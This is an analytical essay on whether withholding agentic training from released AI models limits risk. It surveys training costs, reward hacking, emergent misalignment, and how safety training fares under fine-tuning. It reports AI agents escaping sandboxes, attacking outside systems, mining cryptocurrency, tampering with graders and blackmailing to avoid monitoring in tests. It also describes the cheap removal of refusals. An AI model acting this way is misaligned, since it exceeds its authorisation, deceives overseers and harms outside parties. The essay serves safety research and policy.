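The Composer 2 report has no section on safety testing and includes no test of whether the agent refuses harmful tasks, though Cursor may have run some without publishing them. The report describes isolating each task in a virtual machine, restricting internet access, and watching for odd habits during training, such as writing long trains of thought into code comments. Cursor also tested product behaviour, including how the model handles interruptions and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question, which is the closest the report comes to testing whether the agent stays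 within its authorisation.

### Starting from a model that is not an agent

Composer is an imperfect guide to the cost of replacing agentic training that a developer has left out, because Kimi K2.5 could already work as an agent. The open-weight model INTELLECT-3 is closer to that situation. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model from Z.ai with 106 billion parameters. The team added both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, using up to 512 advanced AI chips (GPUs). At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, 512 GPUs cost about $37,000 a day.

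On LiveCodeBench, a test of self-contained programming problems, INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3%, 8% better than Z.ai's finished version of the same base model. A small company can therefore match or beat the original developer's later training, at least on problems of this kind. The result is weaker evidence about long tasks. Prime Intellect did train the model on software engineering and web research, but it had to rework its system to handle attempts of 72,000 tokens, which is far shorter than some of Cursor's.

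Much of the effort went into engineering. When Senghaas and colleagues spread the model's attempts over hundreds of GPUs, the standard software stopped getting faster, so they wrote a replacement. They also had to drop a method for handling long attempts because it made the model less accurate. They then published their training software, their recipe and a large collection of environments, so the next team can skip much of this work.

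Reinforcement learning is also harder with weak starting models, because it can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That chance is about 57% when the success rate is 10%, but less than 1% when the success rate is 0.1%. At the lower rate, almost every group contains only failures, so there is no difference in outcome to learn from.

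*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes adding agentic training to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that could hold a conversation but was very poor as an agent. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average score on three agent tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%. Training it first on recordings of a better agent raised the average to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7%.

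Larger models can sometimes learn without recordings. DeepSWE started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B and used only reinforcement learning on about 4,500 tasks. In the comparison by Raoof and colleagues, it scored 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, against 29.1% for the original model. The training improved the skill it targeted but did not make the model a better agent in general, since it scored 4.9% on Terminal-Bench, against 7.5% for the original.

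### Copying an agent that already exists

Distillation is usually the cheaper method. A third party gives tasks to an existing agent, the teacher, and records every command and result. It discards the less useful recordings and trains its own model to predict what the teacher did next. Unlike an outcome reward, a recording shows the new model what to do at every step. The new model also doesn't have to reach its first success by chance.

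Adding this training can be cheap. In the OpenThoughts-Agent project, Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recordings of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.ai. This raised Qwen3-32B's average score on seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. The final run took about five hours on 96 GPUs, or about 480 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $1,500 at the rental price assumed above.

Finding the recipe took far more compute than the final run. The team ran over 100 experiments, and each of its standard trials took 160 GPU-hours. A hundred such trials would take 16,000 GPU-hours, more than 30 times as much as the final run, not counting the recordings or the work of some 50 authors. The team compared 95 sources of tasks and found that the choice of source could change the bug-fixing score by as much as 30 percentage points. They have published the data, so anyone who wants the same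 agent no longer needs to repeat the search.

The resulting agent is still far from the best. It completed 26.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas Cursor reports 61.7% for Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench. The two teams used different scaffolds, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Defenders of withholding can reply that it also leaves other developers with one fewer agent to train their own models to copy. If only one developer withholds, though, others can still copy the remaining companies' agents. Even if every leading company stopped selling agents, anyone could still use the open-weight ones and existing recordings of agents at work.

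The most capable agent isn't necessarily the best teacher. When Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest agent, but its student did worst, averaging 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for GLM-4.7's student. One possible explanation is that OpenAI doesn't show customers its models' full reasoning, so recordings of their work leave out much of what a student would need to learn. Third parties could therefore get better results from a teacher like GLM-4.7, which nobody can withdraw.

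A third party can also run the released model in a scaffold on many tasks and train it on its own successful attempts. Davidson and colleagues found that one such method, in which a model wrote and solved its own programming puzzles, cost about 0.04% as much as the original training. Long tasks make this much more expensive. If the model completes an eight-hour task 5% of the time, each success takes 20 attempts on average, or 160 hours of running time. If it never completes such tasks, the method produces no successful attempts to train on.

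The reply is therefore strongest for skills that no available agent has. If the most advanced developer withholds agentic training, others can still copy today's agents, but they have to discover for themselves how to train skills those agents lack.

### How the barrier rises with quality

Training a released model to fix simple bugs or carry out short jobs at a command line costs a few thousand dollars in compute, given the published data and an existing teacher model. A university group or a skilled hobbyist can afford that, so withholding agentic training does little to prevent others from building such agents.

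A budget of a few million dollars doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI studied how far an attacker could increase the model's most dangerous abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure compute budget, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. The resulting model was less capable overall than o3, an OpenAI model already on sale, and at most marginally ahead of existing open-weight models. In cybersecurity, most of its remaining failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

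The study doesn't measure the cost of adding agentic training from scratch, because gpt-oss had already had a great deal of it. Wallace and colleagues suggest this is why more cybersecurity training helped so little. They also acknowledge that their training tasks were few and not very varied. OpenAI used the findings in deciding to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. The findings are still a useful contrast to Cursor's. Cursor also began with an agent but improved it substantially, using far more realistic tasks and several times the base model's compute.

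To compete with the best agents on long-horizon work, a third party would probably need resources closer to Cursor's. That means tens of millions of dollars or more for a large base model, dozens of specialists, and environments that resemble the real work. Very few companies have all of these, and some that do could train their own base model. Withholding is most likely to deter companies that have the money and skill to improve a strong released model but couldn't build one. They could face months of extra work or end up with a noticeably worse agent.

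A developer can estimate part of this cost before release by giving the model without agentic training to a separate team, limiting them to public tools and data, and seeing what they achieve with $10,000, $1 million and, if the developer is willing to pay, $50 million. OpenAI's study in effect tested one such budget, though with a model that was already an agent and with better methods than an outsider would have. The developer also has to decide how good the agent must be. An agent may be able to do serious harm well before it can compete with the best products, and the relevant cost is then that of building the less capable agent.

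Adding agentic training will probably get easier for third parties as the underlying models improve. A model that rarely makes errors can finish many long tasks before anyone has trained it as an agent, which gives a third party many successes to reinforce or to record as training data, while a weaker model produces almost none. If so, withholding agentic training protects least with the most capable models, which are the ones its defenders most want it to cover. Testing this would require adding the same agentic training to base models of different strengths, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for long-horizon tasks.

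## Whether the others are less careful

A third party that can afford agentic training might do it as well as the original developer. The critics assume it would be less careful. Most of the evidence is indirect, because outsiders can rarely watch a company train an agent.

### What care consists of

A careful developer checks its training environments for ways the model could cheat, isolates training runs from outside systems, and monitors what the model does during those runs. It also adds safety-oriented agent training, tests the finished agent, and tells outsiders what it found.

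Outsiders can see little of the work of checking environments, which can take months. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes this work in unusual detail. Many coding tasks come from real projects whose maintainers fixed the bug long ago, so an agent can look up the published fix instead of working it out. Xiaomi caught its agents installing a newer release of the software and copying the fix from it. Its engineers removed leftover patches, build logs and caches, deleted the later part of each project's history, and cut the environments off from the network. They then had a separate "hack agent" search for remaining leaks. It found many they had missed, and they repeated the cleaning until it found none.

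During the final training run, a grading agent gave no reward to attempts it confirmed as hacks. These stayed below 2% of all attempts. The figure is Xiaomi's own and leaves out any hacks the grader missed, but it shows that an open-weight developer can take reward hacking seriously.

Xiaomi had a commercial reason to check its training environments for cheats, as Cursor did when it fixed Composer's reward hacking, but companies have less commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Xiaomi also trained the model to reproduce real software vulnerabilities, a skill that *MiMo-V2.6* describes as underlying the development of attacks. Checking those environments for cheats also makes the model better at reproducing vulnerabilities.

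Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) illustrates how much work the checking takes at a leading company. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and piling up caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

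If a company with dedicated reviewers finds faults in a tenth of its environments, a third party that trains on a public collection without checking it should probably expect faults in at least as large a share.

### How much care changes the agent

Reward hacking can lead to harm beyond bad code. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that models that learned to exploit loopholes while training in Anthropic's own coding environments also behaved badly on unrelated tests. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow fault produces broadly harmful behaviour. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during training tell the model that hacking is acceptable in this setting, so that it still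 hacks but the bad behaviour doesn't spread.

Outsiders can't rerun that experiment because Anthropic's models and environments are private. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open version using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that a correct program would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. Some runs used this setup unchanged, some added an inoculation prompt, and some closed every loophole, with five runs per condition.

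Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score. Eight came from an automated auditor that put each model through 101 scenarios. The ninth tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. The tenth tested whether the model, as a trading assistant, would frame a human colleague for a legal violation to gain a larger role.

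When no remedy was applied, models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompting, the models hacked just as much but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Closing the loopholes also lowered the score, but it requires the sort of labour that Xiaomi and Anthropic describe, while inoculation requires only a one-sentence prompt. Training took only 24 steps, so a third party would not need a large or long project to produce this kind of damage.

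However, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports much less consistent results from AISI. The team trained four open-weight models from two families, again with hints about the loopholes. All four learned to hack under most settings, but even the most misaligned runs had overall misalignment rates of only about 4% to 6%. One of them framed the colleague in 27% of trials, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b hardly changed. According to Jose and Stastny, the AISI team also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Careless training can therefore damage a model badly, but nobody can yet predict how badly for a given model and set of tasks.

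Anthropic has since run a test closer to real agentic training. It deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that its checks had marked as hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model did not go as far before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

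This is the most direct evidence of what happens when a developer leaves out the checks, but it probably overstates the usual case, because an ordinary third party would also train on many sound environments. Anthropic also cites the result to support its own spending on quality control.

Third parties that copy an existing agent can inherit its cheating. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small test in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. When as little as 1% of the teacher model's recorded attempts in the training data showed cheating, the student models learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating worse. Throwing out failed attempts leaves in the successful cheats, so someone has to check how the teacher got its results.

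The original developer can't yet easily take these precautions for a third party, so whoever runs the training has to take them. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate Llama by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking more favourably, but after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. They tested only one model, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might work.

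### What agent-builders disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of agent-builders. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that met its criteria at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, plan towards broad goals, act directly on its environment and handle varied tasks. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and suitable for general work. It also had to be prominent, for instance by attracting at least 10,000 searches or coming from a company worth at least $1 billion.

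Twelve of the 30 are chat products with tools, such as Claude Code, and five are agents that operate a web browser or a device, such as Perplexity Comet. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, where businesses set up agents for their own workflows.

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 agents, including eight about safety and evaluation. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card (a developer's published account of its safety tests) for the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

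The frontier companies published the most safety information, including tests for catastrophic risks and misuse. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The enterprise platforms treated safety mainly as data security and legal compliance, and many left customers to set up guardrails. About two thirds of these platforms' safety fields were empty.

Five of the agents came from companies incorporated in China, and of those companies only Z.ai had published a safety framework. Moonshot AI, which made the base model for Cursor's Composer 2, and Manus each filled one field of eight. Staufer and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers check for documents available only in Mandarin.

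Most of these figures concern building products on existing models rather than training models to act as agents, so they support the critics less strongly than they appear to. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already trained as agents. The index leaves out features of the underlying model, so a platform built on Claude gets no credit for Claude's safety training. Empty fields for an enterprise platform mean that its developer has published little about the scaffold. That developer may never have trained an agent, and its published record doesn't show how carefully it would train one.

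Among companies that train their own agents, the comparison covers only three American developers and a handful of Chinese ones. The index also excludes agents built only for coding. Its criteria favour well-known companies, so it is unlikely to include a small firm that retrains someone else's released model, which is the kind of actor critics worry about most.

Disclosure is only a proxy for care. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. An empty field means they found no public information, so the company may have run safety tests without publishing them. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Xiaomi's account of its environment checks is more detailed than many documents that would count as a safety framework.

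A full record can also make a developer look more careful than it is. In January 2026, the month after the index's cut-off date, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a test. Anthropic, the company with the best-documented agent in the index, didn't notice until August.

### ROME and the firewall

The ROME project is close to the case critics have in mind. Its developers trained Qwen3-MoE, an open-weight model, to work as an agent, using more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes what happened while they generated those attempts.

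Early one morning, the firewall of their cloud provider, Alibaba Cloud, reported a burst of violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a configuration error. When the alerts kept returning, they checked the times against their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine and had used some of the team's GPUs for mining. It had not been instructed to do either, and neither was necessary to complete its tasks.

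The team responded with safety-oriented agent training. They collected scenarios in which an agent might cause harm, exceed its instructions or hide what it was doing, and built a system that adds prompts towards such behaviour to ordinary tasks. For example, a code-editing task might nudge the agent towards altering protected system files. They then produced model runs in which the agent acts safely, for use in later training.

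ROME supports the critics on two points. The safety training came after the accident, and the first warning came from the cloud provider's firewall. A team on machines without such protection might have noticed only a higher bill. But ROME's developers investigated properly, changed their training and published an embarrassing account they could have kept private. Teams that never detect an accident have nothing to publish, so the number of known cases gives little idea of how often this happens.

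ROME was not especially capable. It completed 24.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly less than the agent that Raoof and colleagues trained in a final run costing under $1,500. An agent that a university group could afford to train may therefore be able to do what ROME did. The team reports no damage beyond wasted computing power and the risk of legal trouble.

### The incidents of 2026

The companies with the best safety documentation had more serious accidents in 2026. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic announced three incidents on July 30.

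Anthropic later published a fuller assessment, which added the January case involving Opus 4.6 that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In all four incidents, the model's task was to find hidden information on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside company that built the tests had left the connection open. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the failures occurred in the kind of long-horizon work that defenders of withholding worry about.

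Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real. AISI separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

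Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It has since concluded that the models explained away good evidence that they were not in one, and that they pursued the task recklessly. Its tests before release had not shown misalignment this severe.

One reading is that careful developers fail too, so the critics exaggerate what users lose when someone else does the training. Some of the mistakes were basic. Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and nobody had checked that it was sealed. The leading developers also create risks that smaller companies mostly don't, because they run many thousands of hacking tests on very strong models with the usual safeguards off.

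The other reading is that careful developers find their failures, admit them and stop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. During the pause Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also gave METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

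Nolan (2026) notes in Fortune that Anthropic was the second leading company to disclose such a pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has also said that a significant number of workloads involving GPT-6 Astra or its cybersecurity models will stay paused until they meet stricter security requirements.

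There is some evidence that the later work improved the models. In Anthropic's simulation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That rate is still high, and Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and began looking only because a competitor had disclosed one. But it could search because it had kept the transcripts. A company that doesn't keep or read its transcripts would appear to have had no incidents, so comparing developers by their number of known incidents would favor those that don't look.

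Leading developers seem to differ from others more in how they respond to accidents than in whether they have them, so their response is better evidence for the critics' premise than the number of accidents. Few third parties could search hundreds of millions of transcripts or halt part of their training for weeks. But this advantage depends on choices the leading developers could reverse, since no one forced them to pause and Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August.

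### The harm ratio

Poor care matters to the decision only through the harm it causes, which the harm ratio h compares between a third party's agent and the developer's own. If p is the chance of a harmful incident in an hour of use and s is the average damage when one occurs, then

h = (p_third party / p_developer) × (s_third party / s_developer)

Care mainly affects the fraction with p, and capability mainly affects the fraction with s. The following values are invented:

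| Third party's agent | Relative chance of an incident | Relative damage | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally careful, equally capable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less careful, much weaker | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Less careful, almost as capable | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Safeguards removed on purpose, almost as capable | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |

So a careless developer with a weak agent can do less harm per hour than a careful developer with a strong one. ROME's mining operation was much less serious than what Mythos 5 did, even though Anthropic took far more extensive precautions. But if the less careful developer in the table catches up in capability, its harm ratio rises from 0.5 to 4 without any change in its conduct.

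Care and capability are partly linked. A weaker agent makes more blunders, such as deleting the wrong files, but is less able to complete a deliberate attack. A developer should therefore estimate the harm from accidents and from misuse separately, add the two for each agent, and then divide the totals. A small gain in capability can also sharply increase the harm from misuse. An agent that stalls halfway through a 32-step attack may do almost no damage, while a slightly better one that finishes may do a great deal.

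p should also account for safeguards around the finished product. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it initially disclosed. Its test models ran without those filters, so the incidents overstate the danger of the product that customers use. A third party running its own copy of an open-weight model has no such filters unless it builds them.

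Accidents during training and testing also count, and they cost small developers more per hour of use. If training an agent carries a 1% chance of a $1 million accident, the expected cost is $10,000. Spread over 10 million hours of use, that is a tenth of a cent per hour. For a third party whose agent does only 10,000 hours of work, it is a dollar per hour. If withholding leads many small companies to train their own agents, each takes this risk, so the total risk is higher for the same amount of use.

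The relevant harm ratio is the average across all the replacement agents, weighted by use. In the earlier invented example of leakage, 500 hours a month moved to rivals, 120 to open-weight agents and 30 to further-trained copies of the released model. If the harm ratios for these three groups were 1, 3 and 10, the average would be about 1.8. The further-trained copies would account for less than 5% of the replacement use but about a quarter of its harm.

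Nobody appears to have measured these ratios. OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures and responses have been similar, so a value near 1 is a reasonable starting point for a leading rival. Large open-weight developers probably have a higher chance of incidents, though their weaker agents partly offset this. The evidence on small third parties is so thin that a developer should try a wide range of values.

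The developer can narrow that range by running the same tests on its own agent and the likely substitutes. Anthropic now uses a hacking exercise that has a faulty setup and can't be solved within the permitted limits, and records whether the model goes outside them. The developer has to test the particular agent it would release, because models from the same company can differ as much as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did.

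## Whether the developer's safety training survives further training

The critics assume that a developer's safety-oriented agent training would have protected the agents that others build. That depends on whether a third party uses the released agent as it is, puts it in a new scaffold, or trains it further.

### Using the agent as released

A customer who runs an agent unchanged gets whatever safety training the developer gave it, which may be very little. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, and all 19 models scored poorly on safety.

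Most of these tasks are legitimate requests that become dangerous if the agent is hasty, and few call for a refusal. One asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. The small open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B found the current order for 1,000 mg and raised it to 1,500 mg, which was a guess. Plaut found that the open-weight models typically acted at the first opportunity when they should have gathered more information. A second language model simulates the tools, and a third scores each transcript from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

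With Qwen 3 32B as the judge, the open-weight models scored between 1.23 and 1.80 for safety. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.62 and was about as helpful as a typical open-weight model, so an agent can be both careful and helpful. The older GPT-4o mini scored 1.54, no better than many of the open models. Most of the models compared are now one or more generations old.

The critics' argument therefore applies to a developer that would have done serious safety-oriented agent training. If a developer's agent would have behaved like the 19 open-weight models, withholding agentic training gives up little protection.

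### Moving the model into a scaffold

A model released without agentic training still has the refusals it learned in conversational training, but they are unreliable once someone connects the model to tools.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared what six models wrote with the commands they issued. All six sometimes refused a harmful request in writing while carrying it out through a tool. This still happened 219 times across the six models when the instructions stressed safety. Rules enforced by the surrounding software reduced information leaks but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden actions.

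*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found a similar gap between refusing in text and acting safely through tools. In the worst cases, models acted unsafely through tools on as many as 66% of the requests they refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its safety with tools. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Artificially restoring the signal corrected only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the models, so the weaker signal can't fully explain the gap.

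Models with agentic training also refuse harmful requests less often in a new scaffold. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text, and found that giving them tools raised their rate of failing to refuse harmful requests by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest failure rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1% with them, so it still refused most of the requests.

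A scaffold can also add protection. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model makes a plan, can write out a safety check, and then either acts or calls a tool that ends the task with a refusal. On AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks with harmless counterparts, this scaffold cut GPT-4o's harm score from 0.31 to 0.07 and GPT-5's from 0.11 to 0.06, without any training.

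Agarwal and colleagues also report that refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to over 90% for both models. The zero is probably misleading, because GPT-5 scored only 0.11 on the malicious tasks but 0.68 on the harmless ones, which suggests it often declined in a way the count missed. With the scaffold, GPT-4o also refused 19% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%.

A third party that wraps a model without agentic training in an ordinary scaffold will probably get a less safe agent than if it had started from a safety-trained agent. A careful third party can easily make up part of the difference by adding an explicit check, but a careless one may never think to add it.

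### Training the agent further

Plaut also tested what happens when someone trains a safe agent to get more done. The experiment used four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were unsafe to begin with, so Plaut first trained them for safety on ToolEmu tasks and then for helpfulness.

Both stages used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of attempts at the same task and makes the better attempt more likely. Plaut collected the attempts by running 27 models on every task, then trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half. One judge labelled the training data and another scored the results, which reduces the chance that the models had only learned to produce what the first judge rated highly.

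The safety training clearly worked at first. Given the metformin request again, Qwen 2.5 7B asked the user for the new dose. To measure how much of this improvement lasted, Plaut used the ratio

Persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that the second stage did no damage, and 0 means that it wiped out the gain. For Phi 4, the largest of the four models, the scores in one setting were 2.66, 1.55 and 2.39, so persistence was 0.84 / 1.11, or 76%. The average over all four models was 84%.

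This is the best evidence for the critics' premise about reach, but Plaut's detailed scores give a reason for caution. The following are averages over the four models and both judges, in the setting that let training change the models most:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original developer's | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
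| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |

The helpfulness training left the original models no more helpful on average, and it recovered only a small part of the helpfulness lost in safety training. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, though he doubts it. A company that retrains an agent for its own product would want a much larger improvement, and training hard enough to get one might also undo more of the safety training.

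Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, used training that did make the models more capable. They trained three open-weight models to imitate successful work on websites or in code, and two closed models to do so in code. None of the training examples was harmful. They then measured how many harmless tasks each model completed, and how many harmful ones it completed or refused. These are some of their results, in per cent, before and after training:

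| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

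Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but for different reasons. Llama and Gemini lost most of their refusals. Qwen completed four times as many harmful web tasks even though it refused more of them than before, so it had mainly become more competent. It had refused only 3% of those tasks before training, so it had hardly any safety training to lose.

Harmless-looking training data can also make an agent more likely to cause harm when no one has asked it to. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on artificial recordings of tool use, then placing it in scenarios that tempt an agent to leak information or commit blackmail. Its leaking rate rose from 4.6% to 15.5% after training on recordings designed to be harmless. After training on recordings generated from an adversarial model, the rate was about 24%, whether or not the harmful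 actions had been filtered out. The trained models showed no scheming in separate tests, so the damage was limited, but a third party can't assume that deleting harmful actions makes a set of recordings safe.

Hahm and colleagues found a simple way to restore some refusals, which is to begin each response with a short passage that steers the model towards refusing harmful requests. Starting every response with "I can't" made the Llama agent refuse all the harmful web tasks, but also cut its success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their method, PING, has a language model propose better openings and keeps the one with the best combined score for harmless work and refusals. It raised refusal rates by an average of 68% on the web and 45% in code, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8%.

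PING works without retraining, which suggests that the agents could still recognise harmful requests. When Hahm and colleagues strengthened an internal signal associated with harmful requests, the Llama agent's refusal rate rose from zero to 95.9%. This is more encouraging than a similar experiment in *Behavior Beyond Text*, where restoring the refusal signal fixed few unsafe actions. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear how often a third party could restore the developer's refusals if it wanted to. PING also has no effect if the third party leaves out the opening text.

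### Whether the two results conflict

Plaut found that most of the safety training lasted, while Hahm and colleagues found that agents became more dangerous after harmless training. The results are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways.

Plaut's models had learned to be safe on the same kind of agent tasks that he later used for helpfulness training. Hahm and colleagues started with general-purpose models whose refusals were often weak on agent tasks even before training. Their experiment is therefore closer to a third party adding agentic training that the developer withheld, and Plaut's to a third party retraining a finished, safety-trained agent. Taken at face value, the two results favour the critics, because safety learned on agent tasks survived further training better.

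However, Hahm and colleagues made their models much better at harmless tasks and Plaut did not, so the difference in safety may come from how much the training changed the models. One study also trained on comparisons between attempts, and the other on examples to imitate. They measured different kinds of safety too, and an agent might still ask for a missing dose but no longer refuse to share files illegally. Plaut cites earlier work on search agents in which helpfulness training weakened refusals even though none of the data was adversarial.

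A better test would give a model safety-oriented agent training, then retrain it on data like Hahm and colleagues' until its success on harmless tasks rose substantially. It would then measure both how hastily the model acts and how often it complies with harmful requests. Neither experiment did this, and neither used a leading model or tasks lasting hours. A developer should therefore treat 84% as an optimistic estimate for third parties that retrain an agent heavily.

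### Removing the safety training on purpose

Someone who wants an agent without restraints can train the model to drop them. This is easy with open weights, since chat models have lost their refusals after training on ten harmful examples.

Some researchers are trying to make open-weight models tamper-resistant, so that removing a safeguard would take a prohibitive amount of training. Much of this work is on unlearning, a set of methods for suppressing dangerous knowledge that a model already has. Progress has been poor. Casper and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a small training run. Few developers test how their open-weight models behave after malicious fine-tuning, though OpenAI did so for gpt-oss.

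Leaving material out of pretraining has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering text on biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data made it more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. This gives some support to withholding agentic training, since it suggests that an ability the developer never supplied can be harder to add than a refusal is to remove.

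The comparison is imperfect because filtering removes knowledge, whereas a model without agentic training has the knowledge but lacks practice using it. For short tasks, others can supply that practice cheaply from public recordings, as the OpenThoughts-Agent project did.

### What it costs to add the safety training

Withholding agentic training deprives a third party of less if that party can easily train its own agent to be safe. Agarwal and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how hard this is. Besides testing their scaffold, they trained three open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to decide when to act and when to refuse.

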